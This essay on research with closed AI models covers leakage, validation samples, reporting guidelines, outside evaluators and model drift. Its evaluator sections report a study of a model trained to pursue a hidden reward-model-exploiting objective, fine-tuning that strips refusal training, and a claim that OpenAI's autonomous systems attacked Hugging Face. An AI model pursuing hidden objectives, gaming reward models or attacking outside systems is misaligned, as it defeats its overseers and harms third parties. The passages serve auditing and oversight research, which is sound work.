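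The Lean check also doesn't show how much Alpöge and Claude each contributed, or whether an idea came from someone else's work. In a note quoted by Borretti (2026) in *Re: Riemann*, Alpöge describes choosing to combine two ideas from a simpler setting, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that the model could not have done it without Alpöge's extensive guidance. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 also came with Lean code but still led to a controversy about credit, as Harrison Dupré (2026) notes in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*.

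### Predicting outcomes from text

Most empirical research has no tool like Lean to check a model's output. For such research, *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) proposes conditions under which economists can treat a model as a black box. It distinguishes prediction, where a researcher uses a text to forecast something, from estimation, where the model measures something in the text and the researcher relates that measurement to other facts.

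Prediction requires that there be no training leakage. Suppose a political scientist gives a model descriptions of past bills in the United States Congress and asks which ones passed. If the model read about those bills during training, its score partly measures memory and will overstate how well it would do on next year's bills. (GPT-4o could complete some bill descriptions word for word from their first half.)

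In slightly simplified notation, the condition is:

E[ Σ Dᵣ × (pᵣ / qᵣ − 1) × Lᵣ ] = 0

The sum runs over all relevant texts r, and E means the expected value. Dᵣ is 1 if the researcher's sample includes text r and 0 if not, and Lᵣ is the model's loss, a penalty for a wrong prediction. The researcher doesn't know which texts the model was trained on, so qᵣ is the probability of text r's actual status, in the training data or out of it, and pᵣ is that probability given that the researcher sampled the text. If being in the sample is independent of being in the training data, pᵣ equals qᵣ and the expression is zero. It can also be zero if the overlap between the sample and the training data is unrelated to how well the model performs.

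A researcher can meet this condition by choosing the model and the texts carefully:

- With an open-weight model, the researcher can test only on documents published after the weights. Ludwig and colleagues note that closed models don't permit this, because their training data is undisclosed and the company may keep fine-tuning them.
- With confidential documents, such as case notes on defendants awaiting trial, the researcher can argue that the texts never reached any public collection. This works for a closed model only if nobody has already given it the documents in a way that allows the company to train on them.
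- With a random sample from a known collection, such as economics papers from 2000 to 2020, the choice of texts is independent of the training data. The score is then a fair estimate for that collection, but it may include the benefits of memory and so says little about papers from next year.

Researchers who have the time can also record a closed model's predictions before the outcomes occur. No training data can contain tomorrow's stock prices.

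Ludwig and colleagues apply the same condition to hypotheses generated by a model, which adds to Duede's argument. If the model was trained on a dataset and its published results, testing the model's hypothesis on that dataset is not an independent test. The researcher needs new data or a proof.

### Measuring things in text

In an estimation problem, a researcher might want to know whether Democrats sponsor more health bills than Republicans. Careful human reading would give each bill r the correct label Vᵣ, but there are too many bills, so a model supplies a label V̂ᵣ instead. The researcher knows other facts about the bill, Wᵣ, such as the sponsor's party. Using the model's labels as they stand is valid if:

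E[ Σ Dᵣ × g(V̂ᵣ, Wᵣ; θ) | T = t ] = E[ Σ Dᵣ × g(Vᵣ, Wᵣ; θ) ] for every θ

Here θ stands for possible answers to the research question, g is the equation the researcher uses to find the right one, and T = t means the model's training data is taken as fixed. In other words, the model's labels must lead to the same answer as the human labels would.

In a simple regression of the labels on party, the model's labels give the coefficient β = β* + λ, where β* is the coefficient that correct labels would give and λ is the coefficient from regressing the model's errors on party. The result is unbiased only if λ is zero, meaning that the errors have no linear relation to party.

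High accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a model labels 1,000 Democratic bills and 1,000 Republican ones, and 200 in each group are about health. Its only errors are 100 Democratic bills wrongly labeled as health bills. The labels are 95% accurate, but they put the share of health bills at 30% for Democrats and 20% for Republicans, when the true share is 20% for both. If the model had made 50 such errors in each group, both shares would have been 25% and the comparison would have been correct.

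Ludwig and colleagues prove that a model's labels are safe for every possible study only if they match the human measurement in every case. Researchers can't assume that, so they need a validation sample, a random set of cases labelled by people. In the example, people who read 200 random bills from each party would find about 20 false health labels among the Democratic bills and none among the Republican ones. The researcher can then estimate λ and subtract it.

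Ludwig and colleagues also show that, without a validation sample, a result can depend on the choice of model and prompt. They had five OpenAI models label financial headlines from 2019 as good or bad news, using nine prompts for each model, and related the labels to later stock returns. Changing only the model or the prompt altered the size of the estimated relationship and sometimes reversed its direction. Researchers could therefore try combinations until they found a result they liked. With a validation sample, every combination estimates the same relationship, the one that human labels would give.

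This approach works for closed models because researchers can measure errors without explaining them. But the errors in the validation sample must represent those in the rest of the data, so the researcher should label the sample and the remaining data with the same system at about the same time. If the company changed the model between March and June, errors in a March sample may be a poor guide to errors in the June labels.

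The approach also assumes that there is a human measurement worth matching, which some qualitative researchers would reject. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) points out that, from an interpretivist perspective, one cannot judge an analysis by comparing it with another analyst's. A validation sample cannot settle which of two readings of an interview is better.

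### Studying the products people use

Sometimes researchers want to study a closed product itself. A public-health researcher who wants to know what ChatGPT tells people about vaccines cannot find out by testing a fully open model such as OLMo. The researcher does not need to separate the language model from the hidden prompt, the filters and the router, because these are part of what users encounter. Doctors can check the answers against medical evidence.

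If researchers refused to study such widely used products, the companies would be the main source of information about their effects. This is probably the strongest reason not to exclude closed models from research altogether, although the results describe a product only as it was when it was studied.

### What authors should report

A check is useful to readers only if they can see how the researchers did it. Baltes and colleagues report that among 85 software engineering papers on language models from two 2024 conferences, 18 used OpenAI models and supplied their code or data. Only five of those were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results.

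Their guidelines, the work of 22 researchers, ask authors to:

1. declare that they used a language model and what it did;
2. report the model's version, settings and any customisation;
3. describe the prompts and the rest of the system around the model;
4. provide logs of the interactions;
5. use suitable baselines, benchmarks and measures;
6. include an open model as a baseline;
7. validate the output against human judgment;
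8. discuss limitations and what they did about them.

Some of these are requirements and others recommendations, depending on the type of study. A study that uses a model to label interviews, for instance, raises different problems from one that observes how programmers use it. The guidelines do not cover peripheral uses such as proofreading.

Other fields have their own guidelines. TRIPOD-LLM covers healthcare research, including studies that use language models for prediction, and GUIDE-LLM is a checklist for the behavioural and social sciences. Guidelines differ in how much detail they require. Those for research on human-computer interaction, which Baltes and colleagues compare with their own, recommend reporting prompts according to how central they are to the paper's claims. Baltes and colleagues recommend fuller disclosure, with exceptions for privacy and confidentiality. That seems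 the better default for closed models, because readers have few other ways to recover the missing details. Changing only the format of a prompt can shift a model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points.

Authors cannot report the hidden parts of the system or any later changes to it. Michaelov and colleagues think that giving the approximate version and date at least helps readers see when they should definitely not expect the same behaviour.

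If researchers archive the texts, the model's labels and the human validation sample, others can recalculate the results and look for errors even after the company withdraws the model. They still cannot use that model to label new texts.

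## The case for secrecy with inspection by outside evaluators

A researcher can check a proof or a sample of labels without knowing how a company built its model. It is much harder to check from outside whether a company kept a certain document out of the training data, or whether its internal safety tests were any good. A third group would therefore let companies keep their secrets if they admit a few trusted outsiders to inspect their work and publish their conclusions. Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted versions of this arrangement in the autumn of 2026.

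### Why companies keep details secret

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) gives two reasons for withholding information that bears on safety. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training.

A company that has paid to discover a better training method loses its lead if it publishes the method. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run the model without paying for it. A competitor can also copy a model less directly by training its own model on the answers, and access to raw reasoning and log-probabilities would make this easier. Companies therefore have a commercial motive to hide some of the information that linguists most want.

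The worry about misuse applies mainly to the weights. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of this training. Someone with the weights of Claude Fable 5 could also run the model without the filters Anthropic places around it.

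Privacy is a reason to withhold training data. The data can include users' conversations, so publishing all of it could expose what people typed in confidence.

These are good reasons for keeping some things secret, but they don't justify everything companies withhold. A notice that a model changed on a certain date would help a competitor or a terrorist very little. A company could also name its main data sources without publishing anybody's conversations.

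Anthropic's alternative to publication is to give outside evaluators "deep access to our information" and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks of its models. It wants the evaluators to be experts who understand its systems about as well as it does. It also wants them to be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate.

Under this arrangement, readers have to trust the evaluator about anything the published report leaves out.

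### What different kinds of access allow

How much an evaluator's word is worth depends on what the evaluator could see. Casper and colleagues distinguish these kinds of access:

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to any input | Run tests, try to provoke bad answers |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities | Use that information to guide the search for bad answers |
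| White-box | The weights, the model's internal activity and the ability to fine-tune it | Search for failures more efficiently, study the causes, look for hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data and the company's own test results | Trace problems to data or decisions, design better tests |

Ordinary customers have black-box access, and perhaps limited grey-box access. They can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they must guess where the failures are and will probably miss the rare ones. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain its decisions doesn't solve this, since models' explanations tend not to match how they reached those decisions.

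An evaluator with the weights can calculate gradients, which show how the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. A program can use the gradients to find an input that makes the model misbehave, which is far quicker than trying prompts at random. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model briefly. If that brings out a dangerous skill, the model probably had most of that skill already.

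The weights do not reveal the training text, so an evaluator who wants to examine that text needs outside-the-box access, which Casper and colleagues treat as separate from other kinds of access. A political scientist who wants to know whether the bills in a test set were in a model's training data would learn more from an evaluator who can search that data than from one who has the weights.

Casper and colleagues describe a form of deep access, which they call de facto white-box access, in which evaluators can run any analysis they like on a model's weights but cannot copy them. A company could provide this through a special API or in a secure room, backed by the kinds of legal agreement that auditors sign in other industries. These measures would answer much of the objection about copying. Google, by contrast, claimed when it lobbied the European Union in 2021 that testing inputs and outputs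 would always be a better way to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

They also want every audit to state what access the auditors had. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell whether "an outside organisation tested the model" means a week of typing questions or months of examining the training records.

### The search for a hidden objective

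An experiment at Anthropic gives some idea of how much access matters. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a secret aim, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

The aim concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing flaws in reward models, such as a tendency to give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. Afterwards it also exploited flaws it had only read about. This suggests that the model had acquired a general tendency to do whatever it had learned would score highly with reward models, not just a set of separate bad habits.

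The teams did not know the objective or how the researchers had instilled it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three worked out the objective. They searched the training data, used tools that pick out concepts in a model's internal activity, and wrote prompts meant to trick the model into revealing the objective. The fourth team could only query the model through an API and did not find it.

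The fourth team was in roughly the position of any scientist who uses a closed model. But its failure is weak evidence, since the team may have been unlucky or less skilled. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which of them a company would need to share. The training data also contained documents that practically described the problem, whereas a real fault might arise by accident and leave no evidence so obvious.

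### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit, has tested models for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Until recently it usually had limited access. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access to it and used five tasks to test how far the model might speed up AI research. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

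METR had much deeper access for its study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

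Anthropic showed METR figures on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. METR calls this access unprecedented, in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index combining many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the same data gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed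 that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic's employees, however, said in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR gave these polls little weight. Employees can work much faster while the company speeds up far less, because they still have to wait for training runs and many quick experiments lead nowhere.

The public cannot check METR's central estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic let METR share its broadest conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could list the kinds of evidence that were missing, which included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow the research down. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions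 made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary to get the report, and suggested that Congress demand the full version.

Even so, METR told the public something it would not otherwise have known, because METR had seen both the public and private versions of a report by Anthropic. The public version, published in August, stated that AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told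 readers more than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to two.

The difference mattered because Anthropic uses such estimates to judge how much risk its models pose. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

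### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI had supported outside testing of its models since GPT-4, usually shortly before release. That began to look inadequate after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, the company behind BLOOM. The evaluation group Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that no test of a finished model could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how a company supervises its models, which an evaluator can't learn by questioning the model.

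In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Two of the organisations published their own accounts: Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

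| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
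| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks, unpaid, no published results on internal-only models |

Under Transluce's terms with OpenAI, Transluce staff whom OpenAI approves can read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. They can request more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It controls its report, but OpenAI may ask it to redact non-public information. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

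Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx said that no assessor could read OpenAI's Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. This is a serious limitation, because employees can tell evaluators about things the evaluators did not know to ask for. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

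OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible assessors, but sees it as a retreat from Altman's promise. The first assessments began only in late 2026, so it is too early to say how often OpenAI will refuse requests or demand cuts.

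### Independence

The companies choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back. According to Bot Mutiny, METR has acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that softened its findings to keep its access might never admit it, and readers would have trouble telling its report from an honest, favourable one.

A company can also narrow an investigation while it is under way. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

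Evaluators and companies also hire from the same small group of people. One member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down the offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague with no such conflict reviewed that person's work. Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work.

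Until at least 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pressed for control over what outside evaluators published, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises that report and the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their methods and decide what to publish, but that new firms need its approval for their reports until they know its models better. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports and said that it usually removed only secret details.

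Ten days later Anthropic announced that it was giving METR employee-like access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR staff now have desks and company equipment there. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings but cannot veto publication.

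METR's record offers some reassurance that an evaluator can criticize a company without losing access. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of an Anthropic report which had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR wrote that the evidence in the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than before. But METR agreed with the report's conclusion based on other evidence, so the review gave Anthropic no reason to withdraw a product. We still don't know how a company would treat an evaluator that told it to stop selling its best model.

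The companies also reasonably fear that evaluators working inside them could take secrets to competitors. Ideas under discussion in October included having company staff watch the evaluators and forbidding evaluators to work at two companies at once. Hackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a ban on working at two companies could make evaluators harder to find, since few organisations have the necessary expertise and METR is already working with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

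Evaluators would be in a stronger position if companies could not revoke their access. Congress or a regulator could require this, or many companies could agree to it in a shared contract. For now, the best protection for readers is that METR, Apollo and Transluce all negotiated the right to say publicly when a restriction affected their conclusions.

### Researchers without an invitation

Many people who could usefully test closed models will never be invited to work inside the companies that make them. They can use the public products, but the terms of service often forbid the tests they want to run, such as trying to get around a model's safeguards. A company might suspend their accounts or even sue them.

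*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies make two commitments to researchers. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow accepted rules for reporting the flaws they find. A technical safe harbour would protect these researchers from losing their accounts. An independent body, such as a university, could help decide who qualifies, to prevent companies from protecting only researchers they like.

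This would matter even to scientists who don't intend to attack anything. A public-health researcher who sends thousands of questions about poisons or suicide may look like a dangerous user. GPT-6 Astra refuses flagged users more readily, so a researcher flagged halfway through a study could record answers that most people would never see.

Safe harbours would give researchers only black-box access, so they could not do what METR did at Anthropic. But many more people could test the models, and a company that had promised a safe harbour would find it harder to shut out a critic.

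### What the inspectors look for

Almost all of these inspections are about danger. The work METR lists is mostly reviews of risk reports, tests of what models can do on their own, and attempts to defeat the systems that monitor them. The outside tests OpenAI arranged for GPT-5 covered subjects such as deception, planning laboratory experiments and hacking. That focus is sensible for the evaluators, but it leaves out most of what a scientist using these models needs to know.

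No inspector can tell a political scientist how often a model mislabels health bills, because the error rate depends on the bills, the categories and the prompt. The political scientist would have to measure that rate with a validation sample even if METR had unrestricted access to the developer.

Inspectors could be more useful on questions whose answers are the same for every user. With the right records, they could confirm that a company had not changed a snapshot since its release. They could measure how much of a well-known test was in the training data, or search that data for a historian's unpublished chapter. The answers would often be "yes", "no" or a percentage, and would reveal much less to competitors than the material METR saw at Anthropic. None of the assessments that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in the autumn of 2026 has this purpose.

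### Where the three views part

The disagreement about closed models is partly about values, such as how far science should depend on a few companies, and partly about facts that researchers can investigate.

If a snapshot really stays the same until the company retires it, other teams can repeat a study at least until then. That would weaken the critics' case against using closed models for measurement, although they could still object that the company decides when a study can no longer be repeated.

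The case for using closed models wherever someone can check the output depends on how much work the checking takes. If a few hundred human labels are enough to correct a model's errors, a closed model can save a research team months. If the team needs many thousands, it might do better to train a small open model on those labels.

Researchers choosing a model can use companies' published scores as a rough guide, without an inspector vouching for them, if independent tests on new questions give similar results. If the results differ, closed models may be ahead by fewer months than they appear to be.

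The case for inspectors depends most on whether training claims can be tested another way. Outsiders may be able to tell from a model's answers what it was trained on, or companies may be able to prove facts about training cryptographically without revealing the data. If neither method works well enough, the public will have to rely on the companies and the inspectors they admit, except for what courts and disclosure laws force companies to reveal.

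## Whether a closed model stays the same between experiments

A researcher who tries to rerun an old study on a closed model may find that the company has withdrawn the version the study used. If that version is still available, it may give different answers, and the cause could be a change to the model, a fault in the company's servers or chance.

### Models that no longer exist

On a Monday in 2023, OpenAI announced that it would end support for Codex, its model for writing code, by that Thursday. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 computer science preprints with Codex in their abstracts. After complaints, OpenAI let researchers apply to keep using Codex for a limited, unspecified time. It also kept dated snapshots of its newer models for only three months.

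Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, measured how common this problem has become in research on language technology. They took 74,029 papers published between 2018 and June 2026 from the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics, and used an open-weight model, Gemma 4, to list every model run for each paper. They then looked up when OpenAI, Google or Anthropic announced each closed model's retirement and when the company shut it down.

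Since 2023, 47.8% of the papers have used a closed model from one of these companies. Over the whole period there were 20,575 such papers. By June 2026:

- 71.6% of them had used at least one version that the company had deprecated, meaning that it had announced the version's retirement;
- 34.3% had used at least one version that the company had shut down;
- 6.6% (1,348 papers) had used only versions that were now gone, as far as these three companies' models were concerned.

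The second and third figures matter most for replication, because a deprecated model may keep working for months.

Researchers rarely recorded exactly which version they had used. Only 14% of the 56,359 mentions of closed models included a snapshot name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Most of the others included only a family name, such as "GPT-4", and for these Dong and colleagues used the retirement date of the whole family. They could not assign a date to the remaining 28% of mentions, many of which were just "ChatGPT". They describe their results as lower bounds because they counted papers with undatable models as unaffected. That is reasonable, although the family's date could be too early or too late for any one paper.

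People checked 425 of the models Gemma listed and found that 94.6% were correct. This check would not reveal models Gemma missed, but a second language model produced nearly the same lists. A larger limitation is that the audit treats all uses alike, whether a closed model produced a paper's main result or supplied one row of a comparison. The audit therefore does not show that a third of these papers' conclusions can no longer be checked. It also covers only one field.

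Governments as well as companies can end access to a model. Dong and colleagues mention that the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Fable model in 2026.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known evidence that a model's behaviour can change comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023). They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks that included mathematics, coding and opinion surveys. In the first version of the paper, they asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

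In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed the claim that GPT-4 had become worse at identifying primes. All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a program could have scored 100% by always answering "prime", or zero by always answering "composite", without checking any of them. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always called them prime, while the June version nearly always called them composite. Both versions were guessing, and OpenAI's fine-tuning had apparently changed which answer the model usually gave.

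They distinguish between a model's capability, which comes mostly from expensive pretraining, and its behaviour, which companies regularly adjust by fine-tuning. A model may be able to do something but not do it when given a particular prompt. In the coding test, for example, the June version of GPT-4 added text around its programs. Chen and colleagues counted these answers as failures because a computer could not run them as they stood, but did not check whether the code itself was correct.

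Chen and colleagues later repeated the prime test with 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The choice of composites may explain why this seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. They deliberately used composites with no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, where only about one composite in twenty has no factor that small. The March version of GPT-4 could classify many of the others correctly using simple checks, such as whether a number was even.

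So the March version did have some success that the June version lacked, at least with this prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4's answers averaged 638 characters in March but only four in June, because the June version left out the steps and nearly always answered that the number was composite. Without the request for reasoning, the gap in accuracy was much smaller (59.6% in March against 51.0% in June). The June version may still have been able to do the arithmetic, so Narayanan and Kapoor's main point still holds.

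The distinction doesn't help a scientist whose labels have changed. The June version of GPT-4 was also less willing to answer opinion surveys, which would matter to anyone using it to stand in for survey respondents. But Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots that OpenAI offered under different dates, so their study shows that a researcher should not treat "GPT-4" as one model, not that a snapshot changes after its release.

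### Why identical requests give different answers

Even an unchanged model can answer the same question differently. The main reason is the random sampling described earlier. For each possible next token i, a model calculates a score zᵢ, and the system turns the scores into probabilities using the temperature T:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the system picks the first token about 73% of the time. At 0.1, it picks that token more than 99.99% of the time.

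Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that even a very low temperature does not remove all the variation. Servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly affect the calculation. Successive requests may also go to different processors. Computers round off as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Usually this does not affect the answer, but if two tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. When Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025, the log-probabilities it returned kept fluctuating around their averages.

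Michaelov and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not offer fully repeatable output. A single rerun that gives a different result is therefore weak evidence that a model has changed.

### Attempts to repeat published work

Barrie, Palmer and Spirling had the same language models label the same political texts repeatedly over several months. They also repeated one task many times and averaged the results. According to Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, the labels varied enough to affect the statistical results that depended on them, including whether those results were significant.

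Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose a different standard for replication. They treat each run of a model as one draw from a range of possible results, so researchers should run the task many times and report the average and the spread. A replication succeeds if it recovers the same distribution, even if no single run matches. They warn that overall accuracy can stay steady while the model changes its labels for a few influential texts, so researchers should also check how much their final estimates vary. This standard is sensible for closed models because exact repetition is impossible, but it requires the original researchers to have run the task more than once.

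In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) report the software engineering reruns mentioned earlier. They tried to rerun 18 of 85 studies and could run only five, of which two were partly reproducible and three were not reproducible. Dong and colleagues cite this work as showing that none of the 85 studies was fully reproducible, but the result covers only the five that could be run.

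The team ran each experiment up to 30 times, or until it had cost $500. In one of the original studies, GPT-4 had correctly translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other languages. In 15 reruns, the figure never rose above 56%. In another study, on finding security flaws in code, two-thirds of the original results fell within the range of the reruns, but some of those ranges were very wide. The share of the model's warnings that were correct varied from 50% to 82% with the same prompts and model, so a researcher who ran that experiment once could have published almost any figure in between.

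These failures are weak evidence about whether snapshots are stable. In at least four of the five reruns, the team either did not know which version the original researchers had used or knowingly used a different one. Many of the obstacles also had nothing to do with closed models. Missing files and conflicts between software versions each hampered six of the 18 studies. Retired models, the only one of these problems that open weights would have solved, affected five.

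### Silent faults and substitutions

Companies have sometimes served altered models without realising it. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak, but went undetected for weeks. If a political scientist had sent in 50,000 articles for labelling at the peak, about 8,000 of the labels could have come from a faulty system, and the researcher could not have told this from the model's name.

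In 2025, the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt on three occasions. The company blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. The altered prompts gave users a different product, though Grok's weights may have stayed the same throughout.

Some rerouting is deliberate and public, as when an older model answers in place of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic also planned to weaken answers secretly, which would have been much harder to notice, but it withdrew the plan. Dong and colleagues cite 2026 research on another risk, "shadow APIs", which claim to offer a leading model but may supply a different one. A researcher who buys access through a reseller should therefore record the seller as well as the model.

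These cases show that a model's name is not enough to establish what produced an answer, even when the company is acting in good faith. None of them shows a leading developer secretly serving a cheaper model under the name of a dated snapshot.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Researchers can look for such changes with a statistical test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed one that needs nothing but text. It asks whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source, and it works as follows:

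1. Choose some prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles and asked the models to continue them.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from a trusted copy of the model, called the reference, and ten from the API.
3. Compare the answers to each prompt in pairs. The similarity of two answers, k(y, y′), is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character.
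4. Calculate how far apart the two sets are. This distance is known as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

   MMD = average k within the reference + average k within the API − 2 × average k between them

5. Mix all the answers to each prompt together, split them at random into two new sets, and calculate the distance again. Do this perhaps a thousand times.
6. Find the proportion of these random splits that give a distance at least as large as the real one. This proportion is the p-value. If it is very small, the two sets probably came from different sources.

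The function k is the test's kernel, which measures how alike two answers are. If both sources are the same, two answers from different sets should be about as alike as two from the same set, so the distance should be close to zero.

For example, suppose a prompt asks for one word describing a whale. The reference returns "large" three times and "big" once, and the API returns "big" three times and "large" once. Within each set, three of the six pairs match, so the average similarity is 0.5. Between the sets, six of the 16 pairs match, so the average similarity is 0.375. The distance is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25. Of the 70 ways to divide these eight answers into two sets of four, 34 give a distance of 0.25 or more. The p-value is 34/70, or about 0.49, so the difference could easily be chance. With 40 answers in each set and the same proportions, the p-value would be well below 0.001.

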